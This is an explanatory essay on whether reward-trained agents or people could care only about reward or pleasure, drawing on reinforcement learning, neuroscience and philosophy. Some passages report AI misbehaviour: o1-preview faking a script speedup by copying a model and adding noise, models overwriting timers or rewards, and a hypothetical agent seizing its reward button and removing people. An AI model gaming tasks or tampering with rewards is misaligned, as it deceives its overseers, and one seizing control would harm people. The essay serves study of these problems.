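# Hedonism-lite and total hedonism: could an agent care about nothing but its reward signal?

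## Wanting to feel good and wanting nothing else

An agent, human or artificial, shows hedonism-lite if it wants pleasure or reward but also wants other things for their own sake. A total hedonist wants nothing else for its own sake. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn in the way he thinks human brains do, drew the distinction in 2021. He described "hedonism-lite" as caring about feeling good, though it is "not the only thing I care about", and total hedonism, which he called "hedonism-level-10", as "I care about nothing whatsoever except feeling good". Byrnes judged hedonism-lite to be widespread and total hedonism "vanishingly rare or nonexistent", because for an agent to become a total hedonist, everything it knows about except its own reward would have to lose its value.

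A woman lying in a hot bath hears her baby cry and gets out. She was enjoying the bath, but she also wants the baby to be well, and would want that even if she could not hear the crying. Wanting both is an example of hedonism-lite. A total hedonist in the same bath may get out too, but only because the crying is unpleasant to hear. If he had earplugs within reach, he could use those instead and would have no reason to go to the baby.

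The distinction came up in an exchange about wireheading, which means triggering or altering one's own reward signal directly, without the events that the signal normally tracks. Engineers train many AI systems on a numerical reward, and a common worry is that a capable system would come to want the number itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes (2021) complains that even experts sometimes talk as if such systems plan to maximise future reward. Whether they do depends on how they learn from reward.

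### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward signal, and changes in ways that tend to bring higher numbers later. In a brain, a neural signal plays the same role. The rule or circuit that produces the signal is called the reward function.

When a child eats candy for the first time, a circuit in her brain responds to the sugar on her tongue, and that response drives learning. The circuit is part of her reward function, and its output is the reward signal. She didn't choose either one and doesn't need to know that they exist. After a few candies, the sight of the wrapper and the thought of the shop seem good to her. She has learned to estimate how much reward a situation or plan will bring. This estimate is her value function, and it guides her choices.

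The reward function scores what happens, while the value function also scores what the agent is only considering, and the two scores can differ. In *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack*, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly if they took it, but they never do because their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score. Some people also alter their reward function to match, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram or an opioid addict takes naltrexone.

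What changes the value function is the reward prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. In the simplest version, with r for the reward, V for the estimate and α for a learning rate between 0 and 1:

δ = r − V, and then V becomes V + αδ.

Suppose a candy yields a reward of 10 and α is 0.5. The estimate starts at 0, so the first candy gives an error of +10 and raises the estimate to 5. The second gives an error of +5 and raises it to 7.5. After a dozen candies, the estimate is almost exactly 10 and the error is almost 0. The reward is still 10, but the child has stopped learning from it. If the factory then changes the recipe and the reward drops to 4, the error is −6 and the estimate falls.

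Temporal difference learning, a common method in AI, extends the rule to sequences of events. The error becomes δ = r + γV′ − V, where V′ is the estimate for the next situation and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. A situation can then gain value by leading to another valued situation, which is how the wrapper, and later the shop, come to seem good.

Recordings from dopamine neurons show much the same pattern. According to Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, these neurons become more active when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is fully predicted, and become less active when it is worse than predicted. If the reward comes late, their activity dips when it was due and rises when it arrives. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* adds, from the older study of animal learning, that a cue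 and a reward occurring close together is not enough for an animal to learn. The reward must also be unexpected. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the link between dopamine and prediction errors one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not without controversy.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent also learns a model of the world, including itself, and uses it to plan. As he defines it, the agent learns to predict immediate and longer-run rewards, and takes the actions for which it predicts high reward. It observes rewards only for things that actually happen and cannot query the reward function about hypothetical ones. So when the child plans a trip to the shop, she imagines the walk, the counter and the candy, and her current value function scores them. She is trying to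 get candy, and her plan need not include the reward signal.

Byrnes's 2021 post describes the arrangement as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits those desires whenever they fail to match the reward signal. The agent and the demon together form a reward-maximising system, but the agent alone pursues whatever it currently desires. It can desire only what its model of the world contains, so it cannot want its reward signal until it has a concept of that signal.

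Having a concept of the reward signal is also not enough to make an agent want it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning facts from acquiring desires. A person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a new belief but no new desire. Likewise, the child may learn in a biology lesson that candy sets off a certain signal in her brain and still want the candy rather than the signal.

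### Pleasure, reward signal and desire

Nothing so far requires the reward signal to feel like anything. Byrnes equates wanting reward with hedonism only loosely, because he thinks pleasure has a complicated relationship with the signal that drives learning.

In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure in the brain. Robinson and Berridge, in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall how poorly this fitted addiction. If dopamine were pleasure, a drug user whose dopamine system had become more sensitive should like the drug more and need less of it, and nobody thought that this described addicts. Experiments on how rats react to tastes then led Robinson and Berridge to distinguish "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, says that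 the distinction surprised him and his colleagues, who had thought of wanting and liking as aspects of the same thing. He says that 30 years of animal results support it and 15 years of results in humans confirm it. As *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* summarises the animal work, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters the animals' "liking" reactions.

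In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) is less willing to separate wanting from liking. On his theory, a single specification of a goal, set by genes or by learning, explains both why an animal works for a reward and what it feels when it gets it, which is efficient for evolution. This efficiency is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together most of the time, but it is a weaker reply to experiments in which researchers change one without changing the other.

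Pleasure may sometimes be unconscious. *Pleasure and Desire*, a philosophy blog post, treats the signals that sugar and fat in the gut send to deep brain structures as an example of unconscious pleasure. An agent that cared only about felt pleasure would not care about these signals for their own sake, but an agent that cared only about its reward signal might.

Desire is a third thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. If Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself tea, and her good feelings about tea merely accompany the desire. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sets out two rival theories, in which the essence of desire is either pleasure or reward-based learning. Under all three theories, Nora can still desire tea itself. Byrnes uses the word in a sense close to the first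 theory, where a desire is whatever in an agent's cognition leads it to do one thing rather than another when it could do either. In this sense, an AI system can have desires, and can desire its own reward signal, whether or not it feels anything. Evidence about people who chase pleasure therefore does not apply directly to machines and their reward signals.

### Two definitions of the strong drive

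Byrnes has also put his distinction in terms of drives. In the 2021 post, an agent with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward, other things equal. For an agent with a strong wireheading drive, reward is "the sum total of everything that I care about in the universe", which is total hedonism with reward in place of feeling good. In 2022 he left the weak drive almost unchanged but redefined the strong one, so that the agent wants a higher reward signal and "would do anything to get it".

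These definitions cover different agents. Suppose an agent must choose between options that each bring it some reward and determine whether a sick friend recovers. With hedonism-lite, it will give up some reward for the friend's sake, though perhaps not much. A total hedonist considers only the reward and is indifferent between options that bring the same amount. A third kind of agent could compare the rewards first and consider the friend only when they are equal. It would do anything for reward, even let the friend die for the smallest gain, but it would choose the friend's recovery whenever the rewards tie.

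This last agent has a dominant reward motive, meaning that it values other things but always puts reward first when they conflict. Such a motive counts as the strong drive under the 2022 definition but not the 2021 one.

The difference limits what Byrnes's argument can prove. In 2022 he called a strong drive trivial to avoid, because the agent need only have learned once to value something other than reward. That would show that reward is not all the agent cares about, but reward could still be its dominant motive. For example, an agent could give its friend's recovery a value of 1 and its own reward a value of 1,000.

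The difference also limits what observers can learn from behaviour. An animal that passes up food to press a rewarding lever has shown only that it prefers the lever to the food. To find out whether it still values food at all, an experimenter would have to disconnect the lever and see whether the animal eats.

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes in effect describes how one might build either kind of agent, with button presses as what it wants. An AI system trained to work for button presses may have other drives, such as curiosity. Its designers could keep those drives but make them weak enough that the desire for button presses overrides them. Or they could switch the other drives off and reset the value function to zero before introducing the button. Byrnes compares the second procedure to clinical depression, in which music, company and everything else a person used to like lose their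 appeal. An agent made this way would come close to caring only about button presses, rather than its reward signal.

### Wanting reward, wanting the button pressed, and reward hacking

Wanting a button pressed is different from wanting reward, even when every press brings reward. In Byrnes's set-up, a button on a wall feeds into the reward function, and a camera shows the agent each press. Because the press is easy to see and reliably comes just before the reward, the agent comes to value the press rather than the reward. Byrnes expects this to take only a few repetitions.

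If the resulting agent became powerful enough, Byrnes expects it to try to seize the button and get rid of the people who might interfere. An agent that wanted the signal itself would also have a reason to open the wall and short the wire, but this agent has no particular reason to, because that would produce the signal without the button press. If the button is hidden, so that people score the agent's emails out of its sight and the reward arrives as though sending the email had caused it, Byrnes expects the agent to find sending a good email satisfying in itself. For similar reasons, he thinks it is a bad idea to control a robot with a remote-control reward button, but he doubts that the robot would necessarily want to grab the remote.

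Reward hacking requires even less. It means scoring well on the reward function in ways the designers did not intend, and an agent can do this without thinking about reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives two examples: a simulated boat that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups when its designers wanted it to race, and an agent that learned to flip a red Lego brick over when it should have stacked it on a blue one. Training strengthened the boat's circling because circling scored well, and it would do so whether or not the boat's controller had a concept of reward.

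The same post distinguishes such cases from "task gaming", in which a model cheats at a task someone has given it in words. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to shorten the running time of a script for fine-tuning a model without changing what the script did. After some failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to its weights, to simulate fine-tuning. A model might learn to cheat like this from a flawed training reward or in other ways, such as from documents about reward hacking. The two phenomena are the same only in a reward-seeking agent, which acts because it expects the action to be rewarded and so treats getting a high training reward as its task.

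Alex Turner, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, traces part of the confusion over reward hacking to a 2016 paper that defined it as both exploiting a badly specified task and tampering with the reward signal. A model that hard-codes the answers to unit tests is exploiting the task. Tampering with the signal is wireheading, as when a model overwrites its own reward with the largest number the computer can store. A commenter on the essay suggests asking where the agent intervenes in the chain of causes that ends in the reward signal. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter counts the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, and so doesn't think the model altered the reward function itself.

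A similar chain links candy to the child's reward signal. Eating candy puts sugar on her tongue, which activates the circuit, which produces the signal. If she starts eating a sweetener that activates the circuit without any sugar, she is exploiting her reward function much as the boat did, and she can do so without any concept of reward. If she stimulates the circuit directly, she is wireheading. Even then, she may only have been curious, so the act alone does not show what she wants, let alone that she wants nothing but the signal.

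Byrnes's claim about total hedonism therefore raises three empirical questions. Can a total hedonist exist, and has there ever been one? Does learning from reward produce total hedonists, or agents that also value other things for their own sake? And would a total hedonist remain one as it kept learning? An agent could also become more hedonistic, particularly if it is an AI system that can edit its own values. Byrnes allows that an agent with only a weak wireheading drive might give itself a strong one.

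## Philosophical arguments about whether people want only pleasure

Byrnes thinks total hedonists are extremely rare, if any exist. Psychological hedonists disagree, because they hold that every human desire is ultimately a desire for pleasure or for the avoidance of pain. If they are right, everyone is a total hedonist, and no one has ever shown hedonism-lite. Even the mother who gets out of her bath for a crying baby would want only to feel better, whatever she believes about her motives.

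### The claim and the case for it

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1780s that nature has placed mankind "under the governance of two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure". He meant that pleasure and pain determine both what people ought to do and what they will do. Only the second claim concerns motives, and psychological hedonism needs only a weaker form of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines this weaker claim as the view that only pleasure or displeasure motivates us. The weaker claim allows for weakness of will and mistakes. For example, a man who steps into a scalding shower is still motivated by pleasure if he expected the water to be warm.

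Psychological hedonists can accept that people want watches, food and money. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, distinguishes two versions of their view. A reductive hedonist thinks every desire is a desire for pleasure, so a woman who says she wants a new watch really wants the pleasure she connects with owning one. An intrinsic hedonist accepts that she wants the watch, but thinks she wants it only because she expects pleasure from it. Tilley doubts that anyone has clearly defended the reductive version in print. The intrinsic version is more plausible, and it implies that everyone is a total hedonist.

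Psychological hedonism is still a very strong claim, because a single exception refutes it. Schroeder gives the example of his father, who wants his son to do well partly for the son's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. If that description is correct, the claim is false, even though the father also cares about his sleep. The weaker claim that pleasure is usually the stronger motive is hedonism-lite.

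One argument that people want only pleasure is that a theory with one kind of motive is simpler than a theory with many. Pleasure sometimes motivates people, and a hedonist can describe every other case in the same way. But simplicity is only one virtue in a theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that one could just as uniformly describe people as always aiming at survival or at improving themselves.

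Hedonists also offer explanations for cases where people seem to want something other than pleasure. When a soldier chooses a painful death to save his comrades, the hedonist suggests that he expected a joyful afterlife, or half a second's pleasure in his own heroism. When a dying woman with no belief in an afterlife clings to life although she expects much pain and little pleasure, the hedonist suggests that she secretly expects more pleasure. Hedonists could explain any choice this way, which is a reason to distrust such explanations. A reviewer of *The Moral Psychology Handbook* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it weird that so many people treat egoism, the wider view that all motives are self-interested, as the default, when some motives appear self-interested and others do not.

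Carolyn Morillo offered a more scientific case in *The Reward Event and Motivation* (1990). According to Schroeder, who defends a rival theory, she begins by arguing that desires must be distinct from actions, since they explain actions in an informative way. She then looks for what in the brain provides this explanation. She identifies episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and argues that these events, together with beliefs, cause action. Because pleasure plays the explanatory role of desire, she concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure.

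That conclusion is about what desires are made of, so it takes a further premise to reach hedonism, which is about what desires aim at. *Pleasure and Desire* cites Morillo's book *Contingent Creatures* (1995), among other works, for the view that pleasure is a felt quality of experience, attractive in itself. If such a quality is what draws Nora to tea, it is natural to think that she wants the quality for its own sake and the tea only as a way to get it. A reward event in the brain would then be the only thing anyone desires for its own sake.

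### Butler's argument from appetite

Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, gave the best-known argument against psychological hedonism in a sermon of the 1720s. He observed that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, and that they could not do so without already having an appetite for food. The pleasure depends on a desire for food. Butler concluded that people desire external things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they bring.

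Tilley restates the premise more cautiously, claiming that some things please us only because they fulfill a desire we had for them. This is not true of every pleasure, since a cool breeze can please a person who had not been wanting one.

Butler's conclusion does not follow even if this premise is true. Sober (1992) objects that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Suppose a man with no interest in birds hears from a friend that birdwatching is delightful. He expects to enjoy it, so he comes to want to see a kingfisher. One morning he sees one and is thrilled, which he would not have been if he hadn't wanted to see it. His desire came before his pleasure, as Butler requires, but he formed that desire because he expected pleasure, which is consistent with hedonism.

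The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that a kind deed will not gratify me unless I want to do it, so I cannot foresee the gratification before I have that desire. But the birdwatcher did foresee his pleasure, because he took his friend's word for it. People can also expect pleasure from something because it resembles things they have enjoyed before. Tilley tries a revised version, in which nobody has strong evidence of the coming pleasure before having the desire. It also fails, because a long record of enjoying similar things is strong evidence.

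Other philosophers have read Butler as attacking only reductive hedonism. His argument looks better on that reading, because its premise that a desire for food is not a desire for pleasure seems plainly true. But a reductive hedonist will reject this premise, because she thinks "a desire for food" is loose talk for a desire for the pleasure connected with food. The argument may therefore persuade someone undecided, but it cannot refute a committed reductive hedonist.

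Butler's premise does undermine a common reason for believing in hedonism. People notice that they usually feel pleasure when they get what they want, and infer that pleasure was what they wanted. If Butler is right, getting what one wants often produces pleasure, whatever one's reason for wanting it. The mother is relieved that her baby is well because she wanted the baby to be well. One would expect her to feel relieved whether she wanted this for the baby's sake or for her own, so her relief is not evidence for either.

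### Would evolution have made hedonistic parents?

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson took a different approach in *Unto Others* (1998), asking what motives lead parents to care for their children, as natural selection has made most of them do. One possibility is that parents have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, meaning one that does not depend on any further desire. The other is that their only ultimate desire is for their own pleasure, and they find looking after children pleasant. A parent with both ultimate desires would not be a hedonist, so a mixture of the two also counts against psychological hedonism.

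As Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, reconstructs it, the argument compares the designs in three respects:

- **Availability:** Both designs need beliefs and desires and nothing more exotic, so ancestral populations were about as likely to produce the one as the other.
- **Energy:** The designs differ only in what the desires are about, and it should take no more calories to want a child to eat than to want to eat.
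- **Reliability:** The hedonistic parent must also believe that caring for the child will bring her pleasure, and if she loses the belief she stops caring for the child. The altruistic parent does not need this belief.

The altruistic design is better in the third respect and no worse in the other two, so selection is more likely to have favoured it.

The philosopher Stephen Stich has raised two objections to the argument. The first is that natural selection does not always produce the best design. The second is that the hedonistic parent's belief might be so entrenched that no evidence could dislodge it, in which case she would look after her children as dependably as the altruist. Garson accepts the first objection but thinks the argument can still count as one piece of evidence among others. He replies to the second that the hedonistic design still has an extra part that a mutation could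 break, and that even a small difference in reliability can matter over a long enough time.

A better reply to Stich is that an unshakeable belief that child care is pleasant would not make the hedonist dependable, because something else might be more pleasant. The man in the bath with earplugs within reach may be certain that comforting the baby would feel good. To be as dependable as the altruist, he must also be certain that nothing else he could do would feel better, and in many situations that is false.

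However, the availability premise is weaker than it looks. Pleasure presumably guided animals towards food and warmth long before they could represent another creature's welfare. Selection often extends existing mechanisms, so making child care pleasant might have been the smaller change. Nobody knows which variants arose. Garson calls the argument strong but defeasible. "Strong" seems slightly generous, because the argument gives only some reason to expect plural motives in parents, and more direct evidence could easily outweigh it.

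### Two ways for pleasure to govern desire

Garson distinguishes two readings of Bentham's sentence about two masters. On the first, which he calls inferential hedonism, a person desires anything other than pleasure only because she believes that satisfying the desire will promote her pleasure. This is the traditional view and the one discussed so far. On the second, reinforcement hedonism, an ultimate desire can be for anything, but it persists only because it is associated with pleasure, even if the person has no belief about the association.

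Suppose a woman plants roses because her doctor has told her to get some exercise. Her desire for the roses to do well is at first instrumental, since it depends on her desire for health. She comes to enjoy the work and the sight of the first blooms. After a few years she wants the roses to thrive whether or not she gets any exercise from them, and when she sells the house she asks the new owner to water them. Her desire has become ultimate. Garson allows that desires can change in this way, and that a person can have many ultimate desires at once, including ones that conflict.

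Inferential hedonism implies that someone who asks the new owner to water the roses does so because she expects to feel better for having asked. If she became convinced that the roses would bring her no more pleasure of any kind, she would stop caring about them. Under reinforcement hedonism, her desire is for the roses to thrive. Her beliefs about her future pleasure could change without affecting that desire, but it would fade if the roses and the thought of them actually stopped giving her pleasure.

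The pleasure need not come from satisfying the desire. Garson gives the example of a monk who wants sex all his life but never has any. His desire persists because he enjoys thinking about sex. A person can even want revenge while knowing she will not enjoy it, if she enjoys imagining it.

Reinforcement hedonism is therefore compatible with wanting any number of things for their own sake. Even if pleasure had selected all our ultimate desires, we could still be as far from total hedonism as Byrnes thinks we are. Garson says this should satisfy both Bentham's followers and Butler's. Pleasure need not be among the things we desire, even if it shapes our desires, and the same is true of reward for Byrnes's reward-trained agents.

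Garson draws support from experiments by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In one, a rat drank sugar water, and some hours later Dickinson induced nausea in it. The next time it had the chance, the rat went for the sugar water as before, but it felt sick as soon as it tasted the water and quickly lost interest. On Dickinson's theory, pleasure and displeasure exist to adjust the values of an animal's goals so that the goals serve its bodily needs. They can do this without being goals themselves.

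Garson admits that the experiment does not rule out inferential hedonism. The rat may have wanted sugar water only as a means to pleasure, and given it up when it discovered that sugar water did not bring pleasure. Garson rejects the inferential view on other grounds, chiefly the evolutionary argument, and then treats Dickinson's work as support for the remaining view.

Clinical evidence is a bigger problem for inferential hedonism. Some people with Parkinson's disease compulsively want more of their medication, L-DOPA, although they do not greatly enjoy it and may know that they don't. But refuting the view outright would require a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure from it at all. When Garson was writing, he confirmed with Berridge that no such case had been well documented.

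The weak point in Garson's own theory is its claim that only pleasure can sustain an ultimate desire, for which he admits he has no argument. If dopamine both strengthened desires and caused pleasure, but the pleasure did none of the strengthening, reinforcement hedonism would be false. Robinson and Berridge's work on addiction, in which wanting a drug outlasts liking it, suggests that this may happen. But the distinction between what strengthens a desire and what the desire is for would still apply if the reward signal, rather than pleasure, did the strengthening.

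### Morillo and Schroeder on reward

Morillo's argument assumes that dopamine release is pleasure and that the event that drives action is what the agent wants. Timothy Schroeder rejects the first assumption, and his theory of desire shows why an event can drive action without being what the agent wants.

Schroeder agrees with much of Morillo's view. He thinks the dopamine-releasing reward system is the common cause of action, pleasure and some of the ways in which desire directs attention, but that it causes pleasure and is not itself pleasure. Morillo's best evidence is that the system is active when people feel pleasure, and that stimulating it with drugs or electrodes produces pleasure. This would also be true if the system were merely one normal cause of pleasure. Some drugs also produce pleasure without acting through the system, and rats that have lost it still seem to enjoy tastes,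 which counts against her view.

On Schroeder's own theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When Nora sees that she has tea, her brain's representation of the tea contributes to a reward signal, and the signal strengthens whatever led up to it. This process makes tea a reward for her and makes it true that she desires tea. The signal is essential to the process, but it isn't what she desires. To desire the signal, she would need a representation of the signal that drove learning in the same way. The theory allows for such a desire but doesn't imply that anyone has it, let alone that anyone desires only the signal.

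Schroeder's account also has problems. His theory of intrinsic desire leads him to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping her blood sugar and similar quantities near their set points, which she desires for its own sake. A reviewer of his *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reasonably calls this a stretch. The reviewer also finds little support for locating all pleasure in the single brain region Schroeder proposes, and notes that dopamine signals carry mixed information, with about 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons firing in response to aversive events such as pain. These objections apply to Schroeder's account of pleasure and his list of intrinsic desires, and they do not restore Morillo's inference from what drives action to what people want.

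Berridge has argued that the separation of "wanting" from "liking" refutes hedonism on its own. In the abstract of his talk *Psychological Hedonism Refuted by Philosophy and Neuroscience, Working Together*, Schroeder (2014) says that Berridge's arguments fail by themselves and succeed only with the help of some philosophical principles. They might need this help because the experiments show that liking is not necessary for pursuit, while hedonists make a claim about what the pursuit is for. An addict who craves a drug that he no longer enjoys may still be seeking pleasure and be wrong about where to find it.

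A more careful hedonist can also drop the claim that people aim at future pleasure. The reviewer of Schroeder's book recalls the philosopher Moritz Schlick, who explained action by the pleasure a person takes now in the thought of a prospect, whether selfish or not. *Human Motives* (Carruthers, 2024) develops a similar idea, drawing on recent science. When someone considers an option, her brain responds with pleasure or displeasure, and this feeling becomes part of how she represents the option, making it attractive or repulsive. She need not believe that the option will bring her pleasure later.

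This puts pleasure into nearly every decision. According to the publisher's summary on the site of the bookseller Akademika, Carruthers thinks hedonism would follow if pleasure were an intrinsically good property of experience. He argues that pleasure instead represents its object as good, somewhat as a perception does. A woman who feels pleasure at the thought of her friend's recovery sees the recovery as good, and she wants the recovery itself. Carruthers concludes that people have various kinds of motives, including real altruism and a sense of duty. He and Morillo disagree about the nature of pleasure, and someone who sides with her on that can still resist his conclusion.

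### Batson's experiments on empathy

The social psychologist Daniel Batson tried to settle the question with laboratory experiments. According to a review of his *Altruism in Humans* on the blog Global Dashboard, he spent 30 years testing the hypothesis that people who feel empathic concern for someone in need want to help for that person's sake. He calls this the empathy-altruism hypothesis.

The best known of the experiments appeared in 1981 in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, by Batson and four colleagues. Forty-four female students each watched a young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. After two trials she was visibly distressed, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students knew they could leave if they said no, and the other half knew they would have to stay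 and watch the remaining shocks. The experimenters also led half of each group to think that they shared Elaine's values and interests, and the other half to think that theirs were very different. They expected the students who thought they were like Elaine to feel more empathy for her.

If the students wanted only to stop feeling upset by what they saw, they should have helped less when they could leave. Students who thought Elaine was unlike them did help less. Of these, 7 of 11 offered to take her place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and 2 of 11 offered when they could leave. Being able to leave made no visible difference to students who thought she was like them, since 9 of 11 offered when they would otherwise have had to keep watching and 10 of 11 offered when they could leave.

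The groups were tiny, but the pattern is hard to explain if people help only to escape an unpleasant sight. Hedonists can reply that a student who felt for Elaine might have expected to feel guilty if she left, or to keep picturing the shocks all evening. She might also have looked forward to feeling good about helping, or to sharing Elaine's relief. Leaving would not have spared her the guilt or the memory, and she would have missed the good feelings.

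Batson's group then tested several such explanations one at a time, for example by giving people a good excuse for not helping, which should reduce guilt. Empathic people still tended to help. But each experiment can exclude only the internal reward it was designed to exclude, and a hedonist can propose another. For this reason, Sober and Wilson thought the psychological experiments had not settled the matter, which is partly why they turned to evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also raises doubts about how feasible it is to design an experiment that separates people's basic motives from the ones that depend on them. Still, the experiments have deprived hedonism of its main attraction, simplicity, because its defenders now need a different hidden pleasure or pain for each result, while the altruist explains all of them in the same way.

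### The paradox of hedonism

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the name "paradox of hedonism" to the old observation that people who aim at pleasure often get less of it than they otherwise would. *Explaining the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz, 2018) defines it as the idea that making pleasure the only thing we desire for its own sake can be self-defeating. Defined this way, the paradox applies to total hedonists but not to people with hedonism-lite.

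Dietz surveys existing explanations of why pursuing only pleasure can leave a person with less of it. One is that people are systematically bad at predicting what will make them happy, and a person who chooses everything for the sake of pleasure constantly relies on those predictions. Dietz also develops an explanation inspired by Butler. Butler's premise is that some pleasures come only from fulfilling a desire for something other than pleasure. It suggests an obvious explanation, which is that a person with no such desires will miss those pleasures.

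A total hedonist does desire other things, though, as means to pleasure. The birdwatcher wanted to see a kingfisher because he expected to enjoy it, and it thrilled him anyway. The Butlerian explanation works only for pleasures that require wanting something for its own sake. The pleasures of friendship are a plausible example. A man who wants his friend to recover only because a sick friend is poor company may be pleased at the recovery, but probably not in the way that someone who loved the friend would be.

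None of this is evidence against the existence of total hedonists. A person can want something and be bad at getting it, as a gambler can want money and keep losing it. In fact, the paradox assumes that a person could have pleasure as her only ultimate desire, and implies that she would be disappointed.

The paradox of hedonism might make total hedonism less stable. A total hedonist who understood the paradox would have a good hedonistic reason to acquire other ultimate desires, for example by making friends and letting herself become attached to them. If she succeeded, she would no longer be a total hedonist. But she would have this reason only as long as her pleasure depended on caring about things like friends, birds and roses. She could have the pleasure without first caring about anything else if she had an electrode in the right place, or Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine,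 which could give her any experiences she liked.

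## Surveys on the experience machine

The experience machine is a thought experiment about whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel from the inside. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) describes a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Neuropsychologists stimulate it so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and she believes it is really happening. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next experiences from a large library. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Any distress she feels beforehand is trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss, so she should ignore it.

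Nozick expects his readers to refuse to plug in, and he suggests three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. In a 1989 version, where the stay lasts for life, he adds that people cannot be refusing because they want the pleasant feeling of being in touch with reality, since the machine can supply that feeling too.

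Philosophers have mostly used the machine against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out the argument's premises. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people, when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, say they prefer reality. The second is that this preference is best explained by reality mattering to them for its own sake. The further step from what matters to people to what is good for them is open to dispute. But psychological hedonism is a claim about motives, so it is false if the first two premises are true.

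A total hedonist will plug in if she believes the offer, because she values things outside the tank only as sources of pleasure. A single sincere refusal therefore shows that someone is not a total hedonist. It also shows that she does not have a dominant reward motive, since she is giving up pleasure for something else. She may still be strongly tempted, as someone with hedonism-lite would be.

Agreeing to plug in shows much less. A woman might plug in because the machine offers so much pleasure that it outweighs everything else she wants, or because her present life is miserable. If she is ill, she might even do it to spare her family years of nursing her.

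### How many people refuse, and whether they believe the offer

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students. Sixty-six of them, or 84 per cent, preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version, and 71 per cent of their respondents refused to enter the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, roughly three in four said they would not enter the machine and about one in eight said they would.

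Some people who refuse the machine don't accept the terms of the offer. When Weijers asked his students for their reasons, about 34 per cent of those who refused gave one that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), he suggests that people unconsciously compare the machine with computers they have used, which crashed. Another 10 per cent of the refusals seemed to come from reading too much into the scenario, for example by finding the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own grounds for refusing. Even without both groups, about 37 refusals remain against 13 acceptances. Disbelief therefore can't explain most of the result unless many students misstated their reasons, which Weijers admits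 is possible.

Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality failed to imagine the scenario as instructed, compared with 39 per cent of the laypeople. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Another said that his girlfriend would be sad.

Such answers are among the most useful in the surveys for deciding whether anyone is a total hedonist, although researchers who study well-being treat them as mistakes because Nozick told his readers not to worry about other people. In the machine, it would seem to the philosopher that his husband and son were with him, and he would feel no guilt about leaving them. If he still refuses because of what would happen to them, he wants something for them that he doesn't expect to experience himself.

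### Preferring the life one already has

Hedonists can also reply that people refuse the machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers describes two studies of this bias. In one, experimenters rewarded students at random with a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, and only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap for free. In the other, researchers showed six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of electricity customers, one with an expensive, reliable service and the other with a cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the combination the researchers had labelled as their current one, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

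De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this explanation by reversing the choice. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had lived until then in an experience machine. In the wording quoted in the blog post *A response to experience machine* (2022), the people in charge apologise for connecting the wrong person. The student can stay in the machine and forget the conversation, or go back to real life.

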